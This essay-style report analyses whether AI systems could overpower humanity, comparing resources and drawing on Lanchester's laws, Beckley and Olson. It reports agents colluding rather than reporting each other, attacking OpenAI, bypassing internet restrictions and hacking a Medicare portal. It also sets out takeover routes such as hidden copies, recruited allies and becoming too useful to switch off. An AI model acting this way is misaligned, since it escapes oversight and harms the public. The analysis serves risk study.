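An AI system could acquire tacit skills by controlling robots, watching people work or running experiments. This would take time, but the system could then copy what it learned to other instances. In programming it can already practise on the same computers that people use, so its disadvantage is greatest in physical work such as running a chip factory. Grace points out that a factory's owner can use the knowledge built into the machinery without understanding it, so controlling a factory may be more valuable than having a description of one.

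Other parts of a person's power can't be learned, because they depend on how other people treat that person. A citizen can own a house and sue a landlord. A president can give orders to an army, but an equally clever person without the job can't. AI systems generally lack even the legal rights that companies have. Grace thinks people may also refuse to put AI systems in positions of trust, even if the systems do the work equally well, because nobody can reliably check the systems' goals.

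An AI system might make up for what it lacks by working through people. If it controlled some money, it could hire an experienced technician with a building pass to do physical work. If a president were loyal to it, it would have the president's powers for as long as that loyalty lasted. The system would depend on people who could change their minds, but conspirators and foreign governments have often achieved a lot through such people.

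### Borrowing society's infrastructure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments like Grace's on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that an AI system could become dangerous without first building its own society, because it could use ours. It could run on existing computers and take control of existing machines. It could then use today's robots to build better robot factories, or today's DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They also point out that operators can quickly make enough copies of an AI system to resemble a small civilisation.

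They add that humans started out naked on the savannah and still managed to build an industrial civilisation. This shows that a species can start with almost nothing, but doing so took humans tens of thousands of years and depended on the cooperation that Grace describes. An AI system would have two large advantages over early humans, because the scientific knowledge and the factories already exist. How much time these would save depends largely on how quickly the system could replace the human labour that keeps the factories running.

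The two sides also have different AI systems in mind. Grace is discussing systems somewhat better than the best human, while Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing a superintelligence that is far more capable. Each argument could be right about the kind of system it addresses.

Even on their account, the system would depend for a time on power stations, repair crews and chip factories that people run. Meanwhile, it would have to hide what it was doing, persuade people to help, or make stopping it too damaging. So under the infrastructure reply, the system wouldn't need to build a civilisation in advance, but it would still need access to one. People would have many chances to respond if the transition took ten years, but few if it took a weekend.

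### Which side does each machine belong to?

People who compete with an AI system can use AI too, so it is misleading to put all the people on one side and all the AI on the other. Grace thinks an AI agent has some advantages over a person with an equally powerful AI tool, because the agent has the final goal available throughout the work and doesn't have to keep passing the task back and forth. These advantages matter most for quick tasks. Similarly, being good at mental arithmetic may save someone money in a supermarket, but it is less of an advantage when buying a house, because any buyer has time to use a calculator.

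One commenter on Grace's essay objects that if an AI system is better than a human, two AI systems working together should be better than a human and an AI system working together. That is probably true if only thinking matters. But the human may contribute a bank account, a vote or the authority to sign a contract, and so remains useful, even as the weaker thinker, as long as other people insist on dealing with a human.

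Human institutions may also have AI systems working for them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposes that governments use AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's system could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. The paper argues that without such systems, financial regulators would be relying on business graduates with Excel to catch AI systems that collude in trading.

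AI systems won't necessarily prevent each other's misconduct. In the Hugging Face incident, instances of two different models worked together instead of reporting each other. But the agents all faced the same obstacle, and the incident doesn't show how well an AI system would monitor others if that were its job. Society can rely on a rival system for help only if that system would still follow instructions after another AI offered it something better.

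The resources an AI system runs on also start out under human control. A company owns the chips and the file containing the system's weights, buys electricity from another company, and operates under the laws of some state. A fair count of the AI system's own resources would therefore include only what it could keep using after its owner tried to stop it. For most systems this is currently close to nothing, but a system could change that by copying itself to computers elsewhere.

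### When OpenAI stopped its own systems

In August and September 2026, OpenAI showed that it could withdraw access from very capable models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

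A broader pause followed a month later. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

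These decisions are good evidence for Grace's point about affordances. The models were among the most capable in the world, but this did not entitle them to computing time or customers. The company held the models back even though its rivals could use the delay to catch up. Many people had predicted that commercial pressure would make this kind of restraint impossible.

They are much weaker evidence that people could stop a system that resisted. OpenAI gave the order to its own staff and applied it to computers it controlled. A system planning to resist would try to place copies elsewhere, hide its abilities or make itself too useful to switch off before any such order came. Also, when a company shelves a release, its own employees can still use the model.

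Someone also has to notice the problem in time. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover their probable role until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The week's delay did limited harm because the agents were trying to pass a test, but such a delay would matter much more with a system that was trying to spread.

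### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on people. People have some deliberate influence through voting, strikes and boycotts, but much of their influence comes from being necessary, and that influence could disappear if machines did the same work better.

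Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies have to produce what people want because people have most of the money to spend, and people have that money mainly because companies need their work. If AI systems replaced workers, less money would go to wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. More land and energy might go to whatever the AI systems were doing.

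States also depend on people to pay taxes, fight and run the government, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has encouraged governments to provide education and extend political rights. A state that taxed AI profits and had machines for guards would have less reason to do either. Dependence on people also limits harmful ideas, since an idea that ruins the people who believe it usually loses its believers. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without healthy human believers.

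Trouble in one area could then spread to another. People might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to one that didn't. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. As with the five countries choosing how much to pollute, decisions that suited each party could add up to a result few of them wanted.

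The danger might be hard to see at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford necessities. In their simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers would have little reason to complain until shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

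The argument depends on machines replacing people in almost everything. If even a few essential jobs still needed humans, those workers could demand high wages and threaten to strike. People could also live on shares or government payments after their wages disappeared, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. The least certain step in the argument is that people who lose economic importance will also lose political rights. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country. Several oil-rich monarchies have never had to offer their citizens much of a vote. Existing institutions might protect people for a long time, but nobody has tested them in a country that had no practical need for its population.

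In such a world, people would become unable to resist even if no AI system had a decisive strategic advantage or was unified enough to count as one agent. The usual methods of resistance work only when people are needed, so a general strike, for example, would achieve nothing if machines kept doing the work.

### A mixed society of people and AI

Evans and colleagues are more hopeful about a future without a single dominant mind. They say it is "almost certainly wrong" to expect one machine to improve itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to form a similar system, in which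 no single agent understands or controls the whole.

Their evidence is suggestive but doesn't justify so much confidence. Past leaps happened among creatures that couldn't copy themselves or enlarge their brains, so a machine that can do both might develop differently. Evans and colleagues also cite their own research on "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models they studied did better by producing something like a debate between several points of view, without being trained to do so. This supports the idea that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it also suggests that one model can supply the disagreement itself, so it would need a society of other minds less.

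A mixed society could still contain a dominant group. In today's societies, some people, companies and states have far more power than others. If most AI agents came from a few models and shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, having many agents in different jobs would protect people less than it seemed to.

Evans and colleagues want to limit that risk with institutions that give agents defined roles and let them check each other. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. But this would also make it easy to replace the people in the courtroom one at a time. Evans and colleagues say humans will remain involved, while Kulveit and colleagues describe strong pressure to remove them because they are slower and more expensive. A law could reserve some roles for humans, but it would have to survive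 in a state under the same pressure.

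## How do the resources of the two sides compare?

Humanity has far more people, electricity, money and machinery than all AI systems combined, and each AI system has only a small part of what AI uses. The gap in computing power may be smaller, but nobody knows how much computing power would match a human brain. Having more resources also doesn't guarantee victory. China had the biggest economy in the world for most of the nineteenth century but lost several wars to much smaller countries.

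### What each side has

The table compares recent estimates. Most of the AI figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and describe the end of 2025. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100e.

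| Resource | Humanity's total | All AI | Most for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or instances | 8.2 billion people | In use: 5–16 million instances at a time. Possible: 14–570 million | In use: about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Computing capacity | 8.2 billion brains and almost every computer | Sold: 20 million H100e. In operation: 12–16 million | Used: 1.7 million H100e (OpenAI). Owned: 5 million (Google) |
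| Electricity | Used: about 3,500 GW on average | Capacity: about 30 GW | Capacity used: 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
| Money per year | Output: over $100 trillion | Invested: almost $1 trillion | Spent on computing: about $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) |
| Physical equipment | Every factory, vehicle and weapon, including about 4.7 million industrial robots | Data centres and an unknown number of other machines | Rented: about 17 typical AI data centres (OpenAI) |

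The columns overlap because people own everything that AI uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the world totals for chips and money. Fewer chips are in operation than chipmakers have sold because installing them takes months. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the estimate of 30 GW, which is a maximum, so the average draw is lower. OpenAI uses about 0.05% of the world's electricity even if it runs its data centres at full capacity, and its spending on computing is a similar fraction of the world's economic output.

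Physical equipment is the hardest row to fill in. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and aren't connected to a language model, and nobody seems to have counted the cars, drones and machine tools that an AI system could operate. The figure of 17 data centres is OpenAI's computing capacity divided by 100,000 H100e, which Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives as the typical capacity of a data centre.

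A developer isn't a single AI system either. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers, and the instances serving customers were working on millions of unrelated tasks. About 700 agents joined the attack in the Hugging Face incident. The largest AI system that has acted as one against people's wishes was probably closer to 700 instances than to 200,000.

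### Using, owning and controlling chips

OpenAI used more AI chips than any other developer at the end of 2025, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind's median was only slightly lower, at 1.58 million H100 equivalents, and the uncertainty is large enough that it may have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Which company has the most chips therefore depends on whether we count the chips it uses or the chips it owns.

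| | Who | Amount at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e (90% range 1.25–2.19 million), or 10–15% of the chips in operation |
| Ownership | Google | About 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total |
| Legal control | The US government | Authority over the country where most of the chips are |
| Control against the owner's wishes | Any AI system | Close to nothing |

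Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Control is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

This concentration could help either side. Five companies and one government could switch off most of the world's AI chips, which would be much easier to organise than an agreement among two hundred states. But an AI system that had corrupted or persuaded those same organisations could use most of the world's chips. The remaining 28% would still be several million H100e spread over many countries, so an American order alone wouldn't stop a system that had already spread abroad.

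### Brains and chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use about 164 GW. All the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, and much of that went to ordinary websites, storage and business software. So human brains use about three times as much power as all data centres, and probably more than five times as much as AI.

That comparison is weak evidence of which side can do more thinking, because brains and chips may get very different amounts of work out of a watt. OpenAI's figures imply about 1,100 watts of data centre capacity for each H100e, enough to power 55 brains. One H100e could do the work of 55 brains or of a small part of one, depending on how much computation a brain performs.

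Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is the best-known attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between brain cells and estimating how many arithmetic operations each one is worth. The method he relied on most gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOP/s). He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

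By the middle of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 12 million H100s, according to Epoch. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this total grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year, which brings it to about 31 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the world's AI chips could perform about 6.2 × 10²² per second at their peak.

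| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Total for 8.2 billion brains | AI chips as a share of that total | Number of brains the chips could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10²² | 76% | 6.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.76% | 62 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.0076% | 620,000 |
| 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10³⁰ | About 8 billionths | 62 |

On the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, the world's AI chips nearly match all human brains combined. On the middle estimate they match about as many brains as there are people in Italy, and on the next higher one, those of a single medium-sized city. Better data on chip sales would hardly narrow this range, because Epoch's figures are usually right to within a factor of two, while the brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand or more. At the recent growth rate, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date when chips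 catch up with humanity by about five years.

The comparison of power use is uncertain for the same reason. One H100e uses as much power as 55 brains. If a brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, an H100e does as much computation as 200 brains, so chips are already more efficient than brains. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100e does only as much as two, and chips are about 27 times less efficient.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't be enough to compare how much useful work each side can do. People also use their brains to walk, digest and recognise relatives, and many of the 8.2 billion are children. About 65% of people are of working age. If all of them worked 40 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion workers who never stopped. Chips can run almost without stopping, but even if an H100 matches a brain's raw computation, it can't match the brain's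 abilities without suitable software.

Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. Each time a model writes a word, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the agent's context from memory, and for agents with a lot of context this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on the same estimates, reports that, according to Epoch's model, Nvidia's GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. But when Epoch checked its model against a real AI system, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

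### How many copies could run?

A more direct approach is to estimate how many instances existing chips can run, without reference to the brain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a leading open model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40% of world capacity at the end of 2025. For short requests, with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, they could produce 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens to read, they could produce only 500 million.

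Epoch assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing total throughput by 35 gives 570 million simultaneous instances for short requests and 14 million for long ones, or between 2 and 70 per H100e. The figure for long requests is more relevant to a conflict, because an agent needs a lot of context to keep track of a long plan and what the agents working with it have done.

Far fewer instances seem to be running in practice. Epoch cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens per second, including the tokens that models read. If models read between 8 and 25 tokens for each one they write, roughly 5 to 16 million instances are running at a time, many of them small models that summarise search results.

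These instances aren't equivalent to people. Each produces 35 tokens per second, or about 1,600 words a minute, which is ten times as fast as most people talk. If everyone on Earth talked at once, they would produce about 20 billion words per second, and the Blackwell chips could produce between 2% and 75% as many. AI comes quite close to humanity by this measure, but it is far behind in its capacity for physical work such as repairing power lines.

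### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

The idea that AI systems could quickly rival humanity in numbers owes a lot to a calculation that Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, published in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each was only about as able as a person, as long as there were enough of them and they worked together. Training a model takes much more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own or rent enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. The number that could run for a year is

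$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{run}} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where C is the total computation used in training, c is the FLOP/s needed to run one copy, and the last number is the seconds in a year. Karnofsky took both from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to what AI would need. For a system arriving around 2036, he assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running. This gives about 300 million copies, which he compared with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion and with the US armed forces, over a hundred times smaller.

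Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers can use figures for models that exist. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Construction Physics, and Epoch reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has since grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Developers rarely publish the amounts any more, but three years of such growth would give a little over 10²⁷ operations. Dividing the capacity of the Blackwell chips by the number of instances they can serve gives about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to run a copy on short requests and 10¹⁵ on long ones.

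| | Training (operations) | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions for about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| 2026, short requests | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ | 1 million |
| 2026, long requests | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 30,000 |

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run a model was about right, but the training run he assumed was a thousand times bigger than today's. The 2026 figures are rough because they combine the training of the largest models with the computing power needed to run a probably smaller one. They also assume that chips reach their peak speed in training, which they rarely do, and correcting for this would multiply the number of copies by two or three. The figures are for models that can't yet do every remote job a person can, so they bear only indirectly on Karnofsky's question about human-level AI.

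His method now also leaves out the hardware that developers use for work other than final training runs. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 for perhaps ten days. Epoch found that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A developer that stopped everything else to run copies would therefore have far more hardware available than the training run needed. At 2 to 70 copies per H100e, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could run between 3 and 120 million copies. So the conclusion that one developer could run millions of copies still holds, although the step that led to it no longer works very well.

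Karnofsky argued that if people tried to switch the copies off, AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing the company's work, and that a fairly small safe area could house a large population. A thousand H100e would draw about a megawatt, cost roughly $20 million a year to rent, and run between 2,000 and 70,000 instances. Plenty of ordinary businesses rent that much, so it would be hard to notice. Hiding a million instances with long memories would take around half a million H100e and about half a gigawatt, which very few sites in the world have. In practice, a hidden population would be limited to the size of a company or a town until it had other ways of protecting itself.

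### The reply from copying

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, without explaining how they got that number. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to a small nation, but they give the comparison little weight because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. They care more about how easily the number can grow, since an operator can copy a trained AI onto every available computer. They say an AI population could grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. They therefore think that once there are AI systems that could take over with a million instances, a million will soon be running.

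This seems right if the computers are already there. A company that can run 3 million instances doesn't need years to go from one to a million, and in 2025 and 2026 developers put new models into wide use within weeks. But copying a model doesn't create chips. Once the fleet is full, each new instance has to replace another, and the developer would notice if paying customers stopped getting answers. Beyond that point the population can grow only as fast as people build data centres or models become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, which is very fast for an economy but far too slow to multiply the population within minutes.

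The reply therefore works against anyone reassured by the small number of instances running today, but it is weaker against someone who points to the electricity, factories and soldiers in the other rows of the table, because an AI system can't copy those.

### Why the bigger total can lose

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in comparing countries. In *The power of nations*, Michael Beckley (2018) argues that the usual measures exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations. Gross domestic product (GDP) and military spending are gross measures, which don't subtract what a country has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A country can use only its net resources, meaning what remains after those costs, against others. In a passage reprinted by Mises Wire, Beckley gives the example of a billion peasants who produce an enormous amount but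 consume most of it on the spot.

Net resources are hard to measure over two centuries, so Beckley uses a simple substitute. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, he built on a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that a nation's strength depends on both its total output and its output per person. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{GDP} \times \text{GDP per head} = \frac{Y^2}{N}$$

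where Y is output and N is population. If two countries have the same output but one has four times as many people, the more crowded one gets a quarter of the score.

Beckley tested the idea on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and found that net measures predicted the outcomes better than gross ones. National Review recounts that China had the world's largest GDP and military until the 1890s, but Britain and others repeatedly defeated it during that period. Beckley's index also helps explain why the United States prevailed over the Soviet Union.

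Japan's invasion of China in 1937 illustrates the index. CounterPunch (2019) reports that Japanese industry was then more than three times as productive as Chinese industry. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China had about 1.8 times Japan's output and about seven times its population. If Japan scores 1, China scores 1.8² ÷ 7, or about 0.46. The index therefore favours Japan by about two to one, whereas GDP alone would have favoured China by almost two to one. The index correctly indicated who would win the battles, as Japan captured most of the major coastal cities within two years. But Japan never forced the Chinese government to surrender, so it failed to dominate China.

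The tests are decent evidence that totals mislead, but they don't show that this is because totals don't subtract the cost of feeding people. Rich countries also tend to have better weapons, better-educated soldiers and governments that can collect taxes. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, which discusses a book Beckley published the same year, notes that he treats GDP per head as a stand-in for military efficiency too. The index mixes all of these factors together. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, 2000) gives other evidence that totals mislead, citing the Soviet Union and Iraq, which some aggregate indicators had ranked as fairly significant powers. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, and Iraq lost a war that same year in about six weeks.

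Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources also applies to humanity and AI. Most of the world's output of over $100 trillion goes on keeping people fed, housed and reasonably content, and governments couldn't redirect much of it without causing misery. World military spending, about $2.7 trillion in 2024, is a better guide to what states already devote to conflict, and it is less than three times what companies invest in AI. AI instances have no children or pensions to support, but their chips need electricity and wear out within several years. The money for electricity and replacement chips comes from customers who would leave if the instances stopped working for them.

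The index can't be applied to an AI system, because the system has no obvious population to divide by. Counting instances instead of H100e as its population would change its score by a factor of 2 to 70 without changing anything about the system.

### Usable power

It is clearer to separate the things that Beckley's index combines. A side's usable power in a particular contest can be written as

$$U = R \times m \times e$$

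where R is its total of some resource, m is the mobilisable share, and e is how effective each unit is at the task in question. In Beckley's index, R is GDP, and GDP per head does the work of both m and e. This is only an aid to keeping accounts. It isn't a law, and nobody has tested it as a way of predicting who wins.

Suppose an AI system is trying to take over the networks of many large companies, and whichever side is ahead after a week will stay ahead. Epoch estimates that the world has about 30 million software engineers. Most of them have other work, don't know about the attack or have no access to the networks, so perhaps 1% can help defend the networks within the week. The AI system has a million instances and can use 60% of them for the attack, but each is only three-quarters as useful as an engineer. All the numbers except the 30 million are invented.

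| | Total (R) | Mobilisable share (m) | Effectiveness (e) | Usable power (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, one week | 30,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 300,000 |
| AI system, one week | 1,000,000 | 60% | 0.75 | 450,000 |
| Engineers, two months | 30,000,000 | 10% | 1 | 3,000,000 |

Over the week, the AI system has one and a half times the engineers' usable power, even though its total is a thirtieth of theirs and its workers are less able. If the engineers could hold out for two months and bring in 10% of their number, they would have nearly seven times the system's usable power. They would also have more than the system within the week if the owners of its chips managed to switch off half of them on the first day, which would cut its usable power to 225,000. So in this example, how fast each side can act matters much more than how many engineers there are in the world.

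Societies can greatly increase the share of their resources that they mobilise, but this usually takes more than a week. The United States went from spending about 2% of its output on its military in 1940 to around 40% in 1944. An AI system that expected such a response would have a reason to finish an attack quickly, or to avoid anything that looked like one until people could no longer respond.

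The formula applies to only one resource and one task at a time. A million instances can't be added to a thousand tanks, and a side with plenty of software but no electricity has no usable power. The three factors also affect each other. If the engineers' governments drafted everyone who had ever written a program, m would rise but e would fall, because many of the recruits would need help from skilled programmers. The opponent can also change the factors, for example by cutting communications or bribing the people in charge. Finally, the formula gives every additional engineer the same value, although in some kinds of fighting a side's strength grows faster than its numbers.

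## When does a smaller, better coordinated side defeat a larger one?

Small forces have often beaten much larger ones. Some had far better weapons, some faced an enemy that never got most of its strength into the fight, and some won over part of the enemy's side. Which of these advantages an outnumbered AI system could rely on would determine how much more capable than people it had to be.

### Lanchester's two laws

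During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose each soldier in army A puts enemies out of action at rate α, and each soldier in army B does so at rate β.

Suppose first that soldiers fight hand to hand, one against one, while the others wait their turn. If d duels are going on, A loses βd soldiers an hour and B loses αd. So A loses β/α soldiers for each one that B loses, however many duels there are. By the time B has lost all its B₀ soldiers, A has lost (β/α)B₀, and A has somebody left if

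$$\alpha A_0 > \beta B_0$$

This is the linear law. An army's strength is its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each soldier, much as in the usable-power formula.

With rifles, every soldier can fire at any enemy, so each army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

To find the winner, consider the quantity αA² − βB². It changes at the rate 2αA(−βB) − 2βB(−αA), which is zero, so it stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, it is still positive at the end, which means that B runs out of soldiers first. A therefore wins if

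$$\alpha A_0^2 > \beta B_0^2$$

Under the square law, the larger army benefits twice from its numbers because it has more rifles and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones until the smaller army is wiped out, the larger army has 500 survivors under the linear law but 866 under the square law.

| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed per soldier, linear law | Effectiveness needed per soldier, square law |
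|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 to 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last figure assumes that the larger army fights all at once. Suppose instead that 100 soldiers face 10,000 who arrive in a hundred separate groups of 100. Under the square law, the larger army's strength is the sum of the squares of the groups' sizes, which is a hundredth of what it would be if they fought together. The small army needs to be only 100 times as effective, rather than 10,000 times. Poor coordination can therefore weaken a large side far more than a shortage of soldiers would, and an AI system that could deal with states or companies one at a time would face a much easier task.

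### How well the laws fit

Armies have sometimes been far more effective than their opponents. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 25,000 British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery fought about 50,000 Mahdist soldiers. About 48 British and Egyptian soldiers died, compared with about 12,000 Mahdists. The Mahdists lost 250 times as many soldiers with twice the numbers, which under the square law implies that each British or Egyptian soldier was about 500 times as effective as a Mahdist soldier. That advantage would be enough to overcome odds of about 22 to 1 under the square law, or 500 to 1 under the linear law.

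But this calculation assumes the square law, which it needs to test. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the law, with reinforcements added, closely reproduced the daily number of American troops on Iwo Jima in 1945. But he had no daily figures for Japanese troops, and he chose the values for each side's effectiveness to fit this one battle. Daniel Willard examined about 1,500 land battles fought between 1618 and 1905 and found little sign that troop numbers mattered as much as the square law implies.

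Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) had better data, with daily figures for both sides at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944. They found that neither law fitted particularly well and that several versions of Lanchester's equations fitted about equally badly. One reason may be that effectiveness changes from day to day, as one side attacks and then digs in. Armies also usually retreat or surrender long before they have lost everybody. The laws help explain why concentration matters, but they aren't reliable enough to calculate the odds of an actual war.

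They fit a struggle over computer networks even less well. A defender who blocks an intrusion doesn't reduce the number of attackers, because the attacker can start another instance. A million well-defended servers may not help if the attacker needs only the one that somebody forgot to update. But a single software update can shut the attacker out of every server at once.

Political conflict also differs in that people can change sides. In Lanchester's equations, a lost soldier only weakens their own army. A soldier who defects also strengthens the other army, and a general who defects may bring a whole army along.

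### Free riders and volunteers

A large side may also fail to use its numbers because each member leaves the work to the others. The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Suppose every $100 spent on common defence prevents $500 of damage, and the group shares the benefit equally. In a group of three, a person who spends $100 gets back $167 and has a selfish reason to contribute. In a group of a thousand, the same person gets back 50 cents. If all thousand contributed, each would receive $500 worth of protection for $100, but each would do even better by keeping the $100 and letting the others pay.

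In this example, people stop contributing once the group has more than five equal members. A group whose members have unequal stakes can do better. If one of the thousand owned 30% of everything at risk, that member would get $150 back for every $100 and might pay for some of the defence even if nobody else did. Similarly, a government or a very large company might protect everybody against an AI system because it had so much to lose. Most AI developers have a weaker incentive, since a company that pays for careful monitoring of its systems bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

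Countries nevertheless mobilise for war quickly. More than a million men volunteered for the British army in the last five months of 1914, and about two and a half million had done so before conscription began in 1916. The Soviet Union called up over five million reservists within about a week of the German invasion in June 1941, and moved some 1,500 factories east by the end of the year. In 2022, according to Ukraine's defence minister, about 100,000 people joined its territorial defence force in roughly the first ten days of the Russian invasion.

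Olson's theory can explain the Soviet case, because states overcome free riding by compulsion. This is why they rely on taxes and conscription rather than donations. The British and Ukrainian volunteers are harder for his theory to explain, because one extra soldier hardly changes the outcome of a war and may well die in it. People evidently care about their neighbours, their country and what others will think of them. The theory seems to work better for dull and distant dangers than for an invasion.

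All three countries also faced an unmistakable threat, and each had a government with officers, weapons depots and lists of names. Humanity has no such government, although its states could each mobilise separately. Before anyone can mobilise against an AI system, somebody has to notice what it is doing and tell the people who could respond.

### The Medicare break-in

A minor incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long that can take. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It reports that an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took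 public and non-public data.

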